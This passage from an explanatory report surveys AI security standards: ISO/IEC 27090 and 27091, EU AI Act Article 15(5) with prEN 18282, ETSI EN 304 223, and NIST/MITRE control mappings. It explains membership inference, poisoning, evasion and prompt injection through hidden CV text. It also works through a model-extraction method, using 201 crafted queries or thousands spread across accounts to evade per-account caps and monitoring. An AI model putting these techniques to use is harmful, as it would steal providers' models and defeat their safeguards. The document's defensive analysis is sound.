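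The draft of ISO/IEC 27091, a companion standard on privacy, lists generic measures against attacks of this type, including limiting access, anonymising or pseudonymising data, and filtering inputs and outputs. Limiting access to the clinic's own doctors helps a good deal. Replacing names with codes helps less, because the attacker already has Anna's test results and only needs to see how the model responds to them. If the output is filtered to show the diagnosis without its probability, the simple attack fails, but an attacker can still make repeated small changes to the record and see when the diagnosis changes.

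Differential privacy gives a stronger guarantee, and its formula shows how strong. Take the set of outputs that would lead the attacker to guess "member". The probability of that set when Anna's record is in the data is the rate of correct accusations, and its probability when the record is absent is the rate of false ones. It follows that

correct accusations ≤ e^ε × false accusations + δ

With ε = 1 and δ = 0, an attack that wrongly flags 1% of non-members can correctly flag at most 2.7% of members. With ε = 5, this bound rises to 148%, so it no longer limits the attack. A clinic that writes "we use differential privacy" in its risk assessment has therefore left out ε, which determines how strong the protection is.

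### Guidance beside standards that auditors can certify

ISO/IEC 27090 is guidance, so there is no "27090 certificate" for a supplier to advertise. Two related standards set requirements that organisations can be certified against. ISO/IEC 27001 covers the management of information security, and IsecT's *ISO27k information risk and security management standards* (2023) puts the number of certified organisations in the thousands. ISO/IEC 42001 covers the management of AI. In November 2026, 42Gears, which makes software for managing mobile devices, announced its certification to that standard in IT Business Net's *42Gears Achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification for Artificial Intelligence Management Systems* (2026).

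Both standards concern how an organisation makes and follows decisions. A company seeking a 27001 certificate has to assess its risks, choose controls, compare them with a standard list and record its reasons. It may take controls from any source, including 27090. Suppose the clinic finds membership inference in 27090, decides to hide the model's probabilities and records that decision. An auditor can then check that the clinic hides them. If the clinic never considered the attack, the auditor can ask why, but cannot fail it for ignoring 27090.

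A certificate under either standard therefore shows that a company has a working process, but not that any particular model would resist an attack. A customer concerned about membership inference should ask to see the risk assessment and the test results, and can use 27090 to help decide what to ask.

ISO/IEC 27090 also draws on other AI standards. It uses ISO/IEC 22989, which defines AI terms, and ISO/IEC 5338 for the life cycle. It uses 42001 and ISO/IEC 38507, which is for the people who govern an organisation, for detection and mitigation. A company that already uses 42001 should therefore find familiar ideas in 27090.

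### The companion standard on privacy

ISO/IEC 27091 gives guidance on privacy risks in AI systems. It comes from a different part of SC 27, working group 5, which handles identity management and privacy, as DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 27091* (2025) shows. The project began in 2023, a year after 27090, and the final draft was ready for its vote on 13 July 2026, according to ISS's Serbian catalogue entry, *ISO/IEC FDIS 27091*.

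IsecT's *ISO/IEC 27091* describes the draft that national bodies voted on in early 2026. The draft begins with a process for identifying, analysing and treating privacy risks. One clause, on AI models, covers membership inference, extraction of training data, model inversion, poisoning and insiders. Another covers how to build privacy into each stage of a system's life, and an annex provides a template for describing a use case. The draft refers readers to 27090 for wider matters of security management.

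ISO/IEC 27090 and 27091 overlap most on attacks that expose training data. A security engineer will probably read about membership inference in 27090, and a data protection officer will probably read about it in 27091. This is useful if they talk to each other, but otherwise each may assume that the other has dealt with it.

Hinson finds 27091 "rather academic and constrained". One of his examples is a person who withdraws consent after a company has trained a model on their data, and demands that the company delete the data. The company can easily delete a record from a database, but removing the record's influence from a trained model may require retraining it. He also finds no advice on whether an organisation should build or use a given AI system at all. But he welcomes the draft's discussion of using AI to protect privacy, for example by managing consent or detecting violations.

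### Is the scope too narrow?

Hinson, who has followed 27090 for years, criticises it mainly for dealing almost entirely with deliberate attacks by capable outsiders. Design flaws, bugs and power cuts can also stop an AI system from working, and employees can do harm that an outsider cannot. In IsecT's *AI security standard 27090*, a June 2026 post, he pointed to an MIT study in which more than 200 experts assessed severe AI risks, and noted that the standard does not specifically cover those risks.

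Accidents are worth treating separately from attacks because the two need different tests and often different experts. Suppose a vision model misreads one stop sign in 10,000. A safety engineer can multiply that rate by the number of signs a car passes and decide whether the risk is acceptable. But an attacker looks for the one sign that fails and copies it at every junction, so the average error rate is no longer a good measure of the risk. Other standards already deal with accidents, and a committee that had to agree on both would probably have needed even longer.

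The argument for separation is weaker after a failure. When the clinic's model starts giving strange diagnoses, nobody knows yet whether someone has poisoned the data or a software update has broken the model. Either way, the staff have to decide whether to switch it off and how to treat patients without it. Hinson makes a similar point when he asks about recovery and resilience, since preventive controls will sometimes fail.

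His criticism about insiders is only partly convincing. Much of the advice on checking training data for poisoning applies even when the attacker is an employee. The missing controls are mostly conventional, such as vetting staff and requiring two people to approve a change. ISO/IEC 27002, the general catalogue of security controls, already contains measures of this kind, and clause 5 gives readers a reason to use them. But insiders may know which records nobody checks and which test images the company uses, and this advantage deserves more attention in a standard on AI.

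Hinson also objects that the standard covers attacks only from the system owner's point of view. It does not cover criminals who use a chatbot to learn how to write malware, or AI systems that attack other AI systems, which he calls "robot wars". It also omits the use of AI for defence, and here he cites the excitement over Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. Leaving out criminals' use of chatbots is reasonable, since the victim of AI-written malware may not own an AI system. Leaving out attacks by AI systems matters less for many controls, such as differential privacy, which limits what an attacker can learn whether a person or a program sends the queries. It matters more for controls that rely on attackers getting tired or running out of money, such as a cap on queries per account, because a program can open many accounts and wait.

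The owner's point of view is a more serious problem in the membership inference example, where Anna suffers most of the harm. A clinic that counts only its own losses may decide that a fine is unlikely and do nothing. ISO/IEC 42001 partly addresses this by requiring organisations to assess how their AI systems could affect individuals and society, but a clinic that uses only 27090 has no such obligation.

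Hinson is also right that the emphasis on detection could mislead readers. A company has to notice an attack before it can block an account, but some controls, such as hiding a model's probabilities, work even if nobody notices the attack. For attacks that need only one ordinary-looking query, these passive controls deserve most of the budget.

His last complaint is that an ISO standard takes three years or more, while AI risks and controls change daily. He concedes that standardising anything in such a field is extremely difficult, and that ISO usually improves its standards in later editions. A second edition of 27090 could meet several of his objections without listing more attacks. The most useful addition would be advice for the first hours of an incident, when nobody knows whether the model failed by itself or someone attacked it.

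## European standards that turn attack knowledge into requirements

The recommendations in ISO/IEC 27090 are voluntary, but the EU's AI Act will require anyone who sells a "high-risk" AI system in the EU to protect it against a list of attacks that closely follows AML research. European committees are writing the standards that explain what this protection involves.

### The attacks named in Article 15(5)

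An AI system counts as high-risk if it is used for a purpose the Act lists, such as sorting job applications or assessing who can repay a loan. It also counts if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and that product needs an outside assessment before sale, as many medical devices do.

Under Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act, high-risk AI systems "shall be resilient" against unauthorised third parties who exploit vulnerabilities to alter their use, outputs or performance. The European Commission's *Article 15* lists data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples or model evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. Where appropriate, providers need measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for each.

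The law's list grew during negotiation. The Commission's 2021 proposal, quoted in *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow, 2023), named only data poisoning, adversarial examples and model flaws, and mentioned only prevention and control. Legislators later added model poisoning and confidentiality attacks, which include membership inference and model extraction.

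The EU's legislators did not add prompt injection to the attacks named in Article 15(5) of the AI Act, although ChatGPT had been available for a year when they agreed on the text. The article probably covers it anyway, because its opening sentence applies to attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter a system's outputs by exploiting a vulnerability. A job applicant who hides instructions in white text on a CV is making such an attempt, and the Act classes recruitment tools as high-risk. It is less clear whether "third parties" includes insiders, so a provider could argue that Article 15(5) does not cover an employee who poisons the training data.

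Accidents come under Article 15(4), which deals with errors, faults and inconsistencies. Researchers also distinguish accidents from attacks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes non-adversarial robustness as often concerned with data that differs from the training data, like the snow-covered stop sign that a car misreads. The EU regulates cars through separate vehicle laws, so Article 15 does not apply to them directly.

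Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity and solutions that suit the circumstances and the risks, but it sets no minimum score for resistance to any attack. The Commission has to encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness, but a provider who wants to know how much testing is enough will have to look to the standards.

### How a standard creates a presumption of conformity

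In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI, to be ready by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026.

A standard written in response to such a request can gain a legal status that other standards lack. The Commission assesses the finished text and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a system conforming to the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

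Suppose two companies sell recruitment tools. One follows the cited cybersecurity standard and keeps the records to show it. An authority that still considers the tool vulnerable would have to show why it falls short of the law. The other company designs its own protection and has to demonstrate from scratch that its measures satisfy Article 15. The standard is voluntary, but most companies will probably follow it because that makes compliance easier to demonstrate.

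EU product laws sometimes let manufacturers assess their own products if they apply harmonised standards. If the product contains a high-risk AI system, they can do so only if harmonised standards, or common specifications adopted by the Commission, cover all the Act's requirements for such systems. Without a cybersecurity standard, a manufacturer could therefore have to pay for an outside assessment, even if standards for all the other requirements were ready.

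Providers of recruitment tools assess their own systems in any case. Possibly nobody outside the company will examine the evidence until a market surveillance authority asks for it, so the standard has to be clear enough for a company to apply honestly to its own system.

The request does not cover general-purpose models, such as the large language models that many recruitment tools run on. By October 2026 the Commission had not asked for standards for these models. It refers their makers to a code of practice, which gives no presumption of conformity.

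### When the duties apply

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Less than a month before that date, the EU postponed them in an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). The EU cited the delay in preparing standards as one reason.

| Type of high-risk system | Example | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses (Annex III) | A tool that ranks job applicants | 2 December 2027 |
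| Regulated products and their safety components (Annex I) | A diagnostic model in a medical device that needs outside assessment | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market get more time. If a company first sells a recruitment tool in November 2027, the duties do not apply until the company significantly changes the tool's design. Until then, it can keep selling new copies of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

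This approach suits machine learning less well than it suits lifts, because attackers keep finding new ways to fool a model even if it stays the same. The grace period gives the model's maker a reason not to change the design. A company that wants to replace a vulnerable model with a better one may first have to make the whole system comply with the Act.

The Omnibus also adds a reference to the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of products with digital elements. A high-risk system that meets that law's requirements counts as complying with the cybersecurity part of Article 15, but only as far as the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers it. On 18 November 2026, the European Commission announced a first standard for that law in *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. A manufacturer taking this route would still need evidence about poisoning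 and evasion, which standards on passwords and software updates do not provide.

### What ENISA found in 2023

Bezombes and his co-authors wrote their study for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, two months before the Commission sent its request. They examined how far existing standards already protected AI systems and argued that, because AI is essentially software, general standards such as ISO/IEC 27001 and the quality management standard ISO 9001 could reduce many of the risks if someone explained how to apply them to AI.

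They also identified limits in existing standards. ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO 9001 apply to an organisation, but the right protection against an attack depends on the particular system. Existing standards had too few metrics and test procedures for machine learning, and in practice did little to help companies trace where data and model components came from. No standard adequately described the cybersecurity skills that auditors and testers of AI systems need.

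Bezombes and colleagues considered research on evasion and data poisoning too immature for complete standards. Results were often not comparable, a problem NIST also found two years later. They warned that this could leave gaps in the standards for these attacks, both of which the draft AI Act named.

Software quality standards use the term "data manipulation", so readers may not realise that some of the advice also helps against data poisoning. One of the study's smaller suggestions was guidance connecting the two terms. A note since added to the European cybersecurity standard was meant to do this, but it refers to ISO/IEC 19761, a standard for measuring the size of software, in which "data manipulation" means ordinary processing of data inside a program. The note therefore equates an attack with something every program does, and it should be removed.

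### prEN 18282, the draft cybersecurity standard

The draft European standard prEN 18282, "Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems", is meant to support Article 15(5). JTC 21's working group 5 wrote it, and OWASP volunteers contributed some of the text.

DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the German project record, lists 5 November 2024 as the project's start date. The working group sent a draft out for consultation in February 2025, but CEN and CENELEC did not submit the text to the public enquiry until 7 May 2026, more than eight months after the due date in their catalogue. The Commission's criticisms of the AI Act drafts in early 2025 probably explain part of the delay.

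German readers had until 15 July to comment. DIN sold the draft at prices starting from 149.80 euros, almost six times what it had charged for the enquiry draft of ISO/IEC 27090. The standard was still under development in October 2026, and the catalogue lists 12 January 2027 as its publication date. If it is published on that date, the Commission will have less than eleven months to assess and cite it before the first high-risk duties apply.

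CEN and CENELEC announced in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) that, to save time, AI standards that pass the enquiry may skip the formal vote. The committee would then deal with the comments in the next edition. If prEN 18282 skipped the vote, its first edition would contain known mistakes, such as the note on data manipulation, and the practitioners who reviewed the draft in summer 2026 would have had no effect on it. Skipping the vote is optional, and the quality management standard published in October 2026 did go through one.

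#### The structure of the draft

The public preview, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), contains the table of contents, the introduction and most of the definitions. A provider works through the clauses roughly in this order:

| Clause | What the provider has to do |
|---|---|
| 5 | Set up a cybersecurity framework for the system |
| 6 | Describe the system's circumstances and its assets |
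| 7–9 | Identify vulnerabilities, threats and risks |
| 10 | Select and implement measures |
| 11 | Verify and test |
| 12 | Document the results |

Clause 10 follows the wording of the law almost exactly. It has a part for each of the five items in Article 15(5), and each part is divided into "prevent", "detect", "respond", "resolve" and "control". The resulting 25 headings make it easy for a lawyer to check that nothing is missing. "Control" here refers only to measures that limit the consequences of an attack over time, which is narrower than its meaning in most security documents. The general word for a safeguard is "measure".

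The legal structure fits some attacks better than others. "Model flaws" are weaknesses rather than attacks, and according to the draft they exist independently of any attacker. A sixth part covers generative AI in about a page, with no subdivisions, although the draft defines both direct and indirect prompt injection and language models are the hardest systems to defend. A provider of a recruitment tool based on a language model will probably need more guidance than that page contains.

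The definitions determine what a provider has to test. An "adversarial example" is an input with a small change that causes significantly different and unwanted behaviour. That fits a photograph with a little added noise, but not a phishing page that a criminal has cropped and blurred beyond recognition. "Model evasion" is much broader and covers any attack that alters a system's correct behaviour on specific inputs or classes of inputs. Read literally, it even includes backdoors. The evasion part of clause 10 covers both terms, so a provider who tests only for small changes would miss part of its scope.

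#### Principles that leave room for judgement

According to its scope, prEN 18282 provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure is adequate. The introduction adds four principles, two of which make those criteria more flexible. One states, in line with the research, that nobody can eliminate every cybersecurity risk and that the standard offers no guarantee against all attacks.

The other principle allows a provider to use alternative measures where a technique is not "reasonably attainable", as long as it justifies them in the technical documentation. Without this principle, a standard might require a company to use a defence that does not exist for its type of model. But companies could come to read "reasonably attainable" as "cheap". An auditor may have to decide whether adversarial training was out of reach for a small company or merely inconvenient.

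The draft standard prEN 18282 covers only security problems specific to AI. It leaves ordinary server and network security to other standards, and refers providers to the AI Act's general risk management process instead of creating a separate one. Its drafters took definitions from the draft of ISO/IEC 27090, but prEN 18282 has no normative references (other documents that users must also apply), so a company can conform to it without reading the international standard.

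If prEN 18282 becomes a European standard, the national members of CEN and CENELEC, including the British body, BSI, will have to adopt it unchanged. The UK will then have a national standard written for a law that does not apply there. It will exist alongside a European standard that began as a British code.

### ETSI's route through a British code

ETSI's group on the security of AI, active since 2019, started by publishing reports on threats, data supply chains and mitigation, before anyone had agreed on requirements. Bezombes and his co-authors call this "pre-standardisation" work, intended to show whether detailed standards were necessary.

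The requirements then came from the British government, whose Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* on 31 January 2025 and took it to ETSI. ETSI turned the code into a technical specification, TS 104 223, that April, and then into a full European standard, EN 304 223, which it announced in January 2026. The whole process took about a year, during which prEN 18282 had still not reached its public enquiry.

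All three documents have the same thirteen principles across five phases, from secure design to the end of a system's life. Under these principles, developers should know about AI threats and assess them, protect their assets and suppliers, and document data, models and prompts. They should also test before release, monitor the running system, and dispose of models and data safely. Each principle contains detailed provisions, some required and others recommended.

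Attacks appear in these provisions mainly as examples. Those on threat modelling mention data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference, and another suggests limiting how often users can query a model. A developer can read the whole text in an afternoon and assign each provision to someone. In prEN 18282, by contrast, a security team can look up evasion and find measures and tests for it.

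The ETSI documents are also less precise about results. One mandatory provision requires organisations to design and implement systems that withstand adversarial attacks, but an auditor cannot tell from this which attacks a system must withstand, or how often. The requirement to test before release is easier to check because tests leave records.

| Document | Status | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
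| UK code of practice | Voluntary government code | None by itself |
| ETSI TS 104 223 | Technical specification | Voluntary; a contract can make it binding |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | European standard | Voluntary; no presumption of conformity with the AI Act |
| prEN 18282 | Draft European standard | None yet; a presumption for the requirements it covers once the Official Journal cites it |

EN 304 223 is still useful to a company preparing for the AI Act. It is finished, covers systems that are not high-risk, and includes conventional measures that prEN 18282 leaves out. A company that follows the standard will have done part of the work but will still have to show separately that it meets Article 15(5).

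### How could a standard require resistance to evasion?

A fraudster could exploit a medical device that reads photographs of moles. If an insurer pays part of a cancer claim as soon as the model labels a mole "malignant", the fraudster could slightly change the pixels in a photograph of a harmless mole until the model gives that label, then submit the photograph with a claim. The device is high-risk, so its maker needs appropriate measures against such evasion attacks. A standards committee could write the requirement as a fixed score, a test process or a documented risk assessment.

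#### A fixed robustness score

A committee could write: "The system shall have a robust accuracy of at least 70%." Robust accuracy is the share of test images for which the model gives the right answer *y* and keeps giving it under every change up to a chosen size ε. For *n* images,

*R*(ε) = (number of images with *f*(*x* + *r*) = *y* for every ‖*r*‖ ≤ ε) / *n*

This requirement is appealing because one number decides whether the product passes, but that number is hard to measure. Suppose an auditor has 1,000 photographs and the model classifies 920 correctly. The auditor then runs an attack that changes the model's answer for 150 of those 920. The model still classifies 770 correctly, so its robust accuracy is at most 77%. It may be lower, because a better attack could change the answer for some of the remaining 770.

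The auditor can also try to prove mathematically that no change within the limit alters the device's answer. If the proof succeeds for 600 of the 1,000 photographs, the robust accuracy is at least 60%. The true figure lies between 60% and 77%, so the auditor cannot tell whether the device reaches 70%. A year later, someone may publish an attack that leaves the device correct on only 680 photographs, and the unchanged device would then fail.

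The size of ε is also hard to choose. A small limit does not cover the changes a fraudster makes by drawing on the mole with a pen or photographing it under coloured light, but a larger one may include changes that would mislead a dermatologist too.

Training a device to reach a high score can also harm patients. Suppose that adversarial training raises the device's robust accuracy from 50% to 70% but lowers its ordinary accuracy from 92% to 88%. The device would resist fraud better, but it would give 40 more wrong answers for every 1,000 genuine photographs. A committee that covers everything from recruitment to medicine cannot choose one score that balances these risks sensibly for every use.

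#### A required test process

Alternatively, the committee could write, "The provider shall test the system against white-box and black-box evasion attacks, adapt the attacks to the system's defences, and record the settings and results." The auditor can check each part of this requirement. They can see whether the provider ran both kinds of attack, whether the recorded model matches the one on sale, and whether repeating the test gives the same success rate.

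If an attack fails on all 300 randomly chosen photographs, the auditor can be 95% confident that it would succeed on fewer than about 1% of similar ones. But this result applies only to the attack and settings tested. A black-box attack that often needs 1,000 queries will look harmless if the provider stops it after 50. The committee therefore has to specify a minimum attack effort or require the provider to justify the effort it chose.

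White-box tests also need access to the model's parameters, which a company that buys its model from a supplier may not have. Under the amended AI Act, the two companies must agree in writing on the technical access the buyer needs to comply. Suppliers of tools and components released under a free licence are exempt, but the exemption does not cover general-purpose models.

Clause 11 of prEN 18282 appears to follow this approach. Its section on adversarial testing has headings on choosing relevant attacks, designing and running the tests, and assumptions about what the attacker knows. Another heading, "life cycle triggers", presumably covers when a provider has to test again, for instance after retraining. The passage on acceptance criteria, near the end of the clause, is too short to hold thresholds for every type of system, so it probably leaves providers to set their own.

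#### A documented risk assessment

The committee could instead require the provider to "identify and assess the risks of evasion and justify the measures selected". This wording works for every kind of system and does not go out of date when a new attack appears. It also allows measures that would not improve the model's results in any test. For example, the insurer could wait for a laboratory result before paying, so that the fraudster would get no money even though the altered photograph would still fool the model.

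Auditors can check that the assessment exists, that it covers the known attacks and that the device maker has put the chosen measures in place. They can also challenge the reasoning. For example, if the device maker writes that nobody has a motive to alter a photograph, an auditor who knows about insurance fraud can object. A less experienced auditor may accept the claim, and a well-written document can pass even if nobody has tested the model by attacking it.

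| Requirement | What an auditor can verify | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed robustness score | Whether the system passes particular attacks, or a proof within a set limit | The exact score; changes outside the limit; whether the threshold suits the product |
| Test process | Which attacks the provider ran, with what settings and results | Attacks that nobody tried |
| Risk assessment | Whether the provider considered evasion and applied its chosen measures | Whether the reasoning is right and the measures work |

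#### A combined requirement

The strongest general requirement would combine a risk assessment with tests and make the provider set limits on attack success in advance. It might read: "Before testing, the provider shall record the changes an attacker could make to an input and the highest attack success rate it accepts for each, with reasons. The provider shall test the system against these changes and shall not release it if any rate exceeds its recorded limit."

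A company that chooses its limit after seeing the results can always pass. If the device maker has to write down a limit of 5% before testing and then measures 15%, it has to improve the model, restrict how people use it, or explain to the auditor why it raised the limit. The auditor still cannot prove that the device resists evasion, but can show that the maker exceeded its own limit.

A company could still choose a generous limit. Committees that write standards for particular products could prevent this by setting a minimum score for one type of device, with a fixed camera, a known set of diagnoses and a realistic attacker. Bezombes and his co-authors recommended sector-specific standards where necessary, and a fixed score makes far more sense in such a standard than in one for all high-risk AI. Dermatologists could then help decide how many extra misdiagnoses are acceptable in return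 for better protection against attacks.

The person checking the evidence also needs to know how evasion works. Under the Omnibus, outside assessment organisations will have their competence listed by type of AI technology as well as by type of product. Some bodies already approved under existing product laws may assess high-risk AI before they have a separate designation under the AI Act, but they must apply for it by 28 January 2028. An inspector with twenty years' experience of medical devices may never have attacked a neural network, and could easily accept a test that stopped after 50 queries.

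## From attack lists to security controls in the United States

A rival can copy a company's recruitment tool by sending it applications and recording the scores. This attack has a number in NIST's taxonomy, and MITRE's ATLAS records how attackers have carried it out, but the company's security team still has to decide what to do about it. European committees are writing a new standard to guide that decision. In the United States, NIST and MITRE are using a catalogue of controls that federal agencies and many companies already use, and are working out which controls help against each attack.

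### SP 800-53 and control overlays

The catalogue, NIST Special Publication 800-53, contains more than 1,000 controls and enhancements. An enhancement adds to a control to make it stricter or more specific. Each entry has a code, such as AC-06 for "least privilege", which limits people and programs to the access they need for their work. RA-05 requires an organisation to scan for vulnerabilities but leaves the frequency blank for the organisation to fill in. Blanks like this let a bank and a weather service use the same text. A discussion after each control explains it without adding requirements.

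Each agency applies only part of the catalogue. It first rates the harm a breach would do as low, moderate or high, then starts from the baseline, the list of controls for that level. A control overlay adapts that list to one kind of system. Pillitteri and Vassilev (2025), in *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays*, explained that an overlay can add, change or remove controls and set values the controls leave blank, and that anyone may write one. Vassilev is also the first author of NIST's taxonomy, so the same person works on both the list of attacks and the controls.

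### NIST's overlays for AI systems

NIST released a concept paper for the overlays on 14 August 2025 and opened a Slack channel to discuss them. It invited practitioners who were already following its Cyber AI Profile (NIST, *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*, 2025). Members can question the staff who write the overlays, and can also send comments by email or attend workshops. An engineer who has dealt with a poisoned dataset can therefore tell NIST about it the same day, without paying a fee or being nominated by a national body.

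In January 2026 an annotated outline, NIST (2026), divided the work into five volumes:

| Volume | Subject |
|---|---|
| IR 8605 | Overview and method |
| IR 8605A | Using and fine-tuning predictive AI |
| IR 8605B | Adapting and using generative AI |
| IR 8605C | Controls for AI developers |
| IR 8605D | Using agents, alone or in groups |

The project is late. NIST originally planned to issue a public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In its January outline, it moved the first two volumes to between April and June 2026. NIST last revised the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, on 20 October, when it renamed the overlays, and the page still lists nothing after the January outline. NIST plans to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources. Agents come last in the series, although NIST's newest draft taxonomy is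 mainly about them.

NIST first matches each attack in its 2025 taxonomy to controls in SP 800-53, then notes which controls an organisation should already have, and finally tailors the controls to a particular use. It assumes that the organisation has a working security programme and has applied the moderate baseline, and it asked reviewers whether that assumption is sensible. A ten-person company that has done neither would have to do both first.

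NIST chose two uses of predictive AI. In one, a model reads sensor data and predicts when a machine will break down. In the other, a model scans CVs, predicts which candidates will succeed, and learns from later interviews and hires. The second is easier to attack because it takes input from the public.

The outline covers 11 controls as examples, five of which are already in the moderate baseline. For least privilege, NIST suggests giving training pipelines and monitoring programs their own identities and restricting each to the datasets it needs. For impact analysis, NIST notes that a minor configuration change can alter a model's behaviour, so the analysis also has to cover software libraries and data pipelines.

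All 11 entries add to the discussion of a control, but none changes the control's wording. Only one, on vulnerability scanning, suggests a value for a blank. NIST calls the examples illustrative and lists another 48 candidates, ranging from differential privacy to automatic voltage controls. On this evidence, though, the first overlay will mostly explain familiar requirements to people who run AI systems.

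### The Cyber AI Profile

The Cyber AI Profile may be more useful to managers who do not choose individual controls. It adapts NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which lists results that a security programme should achieve, such as detecting harmful events on a network, and lets organisations decide how to achieve them. Mondaq's legal commentary describes the overlays as a complement to the Profile because they give more detailed implementation instructions.

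*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, is a draft numbered IR 8596. Julie Snyder of MITRE, a co-author, was scheduled to present it at the January 2026 workshop, just before a session on the overlays (NIST, 2026).

The Profile has three areas. "Secure" is about protecting an organisation's own AI systems, and is the area where AML is relevant. "Thwart" concerns attackers who use AI, for example to write phishing messages, and "Defend" concerns the use of AI to detect and analyse attacks. Gary Hinson criticised ISO/IEC 27090 for leaving out both attackers' and defenders' use of AI. A company could use ISO/IEC 27090 for the first area and the Profile to see what else it has to plan for.

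### SAFE-AI

MITRE connected attacks to SP 800-53 before NIST started its overlays. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, April 2025) linked 40 threats to 100 controls because NIST had not yet issued its own guidance for securing AI systems. Each threat has an identifier from ATLAS or ATT&CK.

For each threat, Kressel and colleagues consider four parts of a system: its environment (such as networks and storage), the AI software, the model and the data. For example, the environment needs access enforcement, least privilege and the removal of unused functions to protect against the loss of a model. They also wrote interview questions, with expected answers, for the assessors who check a system before an agency approves it. Assessors can add these to their existing process.

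The most useful column describes the risk that remains after all the controls are in place. For indirect prompt injection, Kressel and colleagues list six controls but acknowledge that "there is a limit to how effective the controls can be", because the text can come from any source the organisation does not control. A manager who approves a chatbot needs to know about this remaining risk as well as the six controls.

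The mapping is uneven. SAFE-AI lists only one control for model poisoning, on supply chains, while Pillitteri and Vassilev listed 11 in an example and indicated that there were more. SAFE-AI treats data poisoning and backdoors as separate threats with their own controls, which explains some of the difference, but a team that looks up only "model poisoning" would miss most of the relevant controls. A few entries mention tax forms and a Google product that reads documents, so MITRE probably first wrote them for the US tax authority. Other users will have to adapt them.

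### Copying a model with repeated queries

The recruitment tool shows how far these controls go. Imagine that it uses one of the simplest predictive models, which turns each application into *n* numbers, such as years of experience, and gives each number a weight. The tool reports the probability *p* that the candidate will succeed, where

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

The model consists entirely of the weights *w* and the constant *b*. If the attacker submits an application in which every *x* is zero, they can work out *b* from the score. A second application, in which *x*₁ is one and every other *x* is zero, reveals *w*₁, and so on for the other weights. With 200 numbers per application, the attacker has an exact copy of the model after 201 queries.

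Kressel and colleagues cover this attack under "model exposure", which they link to the ATLAS technique for extracting information through a model's query interface. They select 15 controls. Most of them, including encryption, separation of duties and limits on who can change the software, protect the stored model from intruders. NIST's outline links three controls specifically to model extraction. The table shows how the main controls work against a paying customer who only sends queries.

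| Control | Selected by | What it does here | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege (AC-06) | SAFE-AI | Limits who can query the tool or open the model file | The customer has permission to query |
| Event logging (AU-02) | SAFE-AI | Keeps a record for investigators | The copy already exists when they read it |
| Tainting (SI-20) | SAFE-AI | Plants unusual data that can later expose a copy | Does not prevent copying |
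| Monitoring for denial of service (SC-05(03)) | NIST | Raises an alert about uncontrolled queries | 201 queries do not strain the system |
| Preventing exfiltration (SC-07(10)) | NIST | Makes the owner block leaks and test for them | Every score gives away a little of the model |
| Real-time monitoring (SI-04(02)) | NIST | Flags activity outside set limits | Queries that look like normal use |

The attacker can use ordinary CVs instead of 200 nearly empty applications, which monitoring would probably catch. A recruitment agency may send 201 CVs in a morning, and if they are sufficiently different, they give 201 equations with 201 unknowns, which a laptop can solve in a moment.

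Exfiltration is the most awkward fit. The control was designed for secrets that leave through a route the owner did not intend, such as a hidden connection to an outside server. In model extraction, the secret leaves in the answers that customers pay for, so an owner who took "prevent" literally would have to switch off the product. SAFE-AI comes close to acknowledging this when it notes, under remaining risk, that information about a model may escape "through authorized channels during routine use", which fairly describes the whole attack.

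The owner can slow copying by having the tool answer only "interview" or "reject". The attacker then has to adjust one number at a time until the answer flips. Halving the range 20 times locates that point to about one part in a million, so 200 numbers take roughly 4,000 queries. This is enough to reproduce the tool's decisions, provided the numbers can take fractional values. At 100 queries a day per account, the attack takes 40 days rather than three, though someone with 40 accounts can still finish in a day.

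A rule about hiding scores would naturally belong under output filtering (SI-15), which is among NIST's 48 further candidates but has no text yet. SAFE-AI does not select that control for model exposure. SAFE-AI does select protection against denial of service, where a query cap would naturally go, but under a separate threat called "insecure APIs".

Extracting a larger model takes far more queries, but attackers can spread them across many accounts. In the extraction of Claude that ATLAS records, the attackers averaged about 670 queries per account. A cap of 1,000 queries per account would not have affected a typical account. To be useful, a limit would have had to apply to groups of accounts that behave alike, and neither set of controls includes such a limit.

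### Agents, incidents and the new risk framework

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests advanced models and writes voluntary guidelines with AI companies. In January 2026, it issued a request for information that asked whether its existing frameworks need additions for agents. The questions covered both hijacked agents and agents that pursue a goal in harmful ways without having been attacked.

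Respondents most often asked NIST to add overlays and profiles for agents to its existing material rather than build a separate framework, according to a summary of the replies by the Technology Policy Institute (2026). They included Amazon, Microsoft, the trade group ITI and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Amazon and Microsoft have spent years meeting SP 800-53 to sell cloud services to the government, so a new framework would cost them money and could help competitors. CSET has no such interest, which makes the agreement more convincing. Other respondents had different priorities. Writing for the Future of Life Institute, Mallah (2026) discussed large-scale risks from autonomous and multi-agent systems in *NIST RFI Response*.

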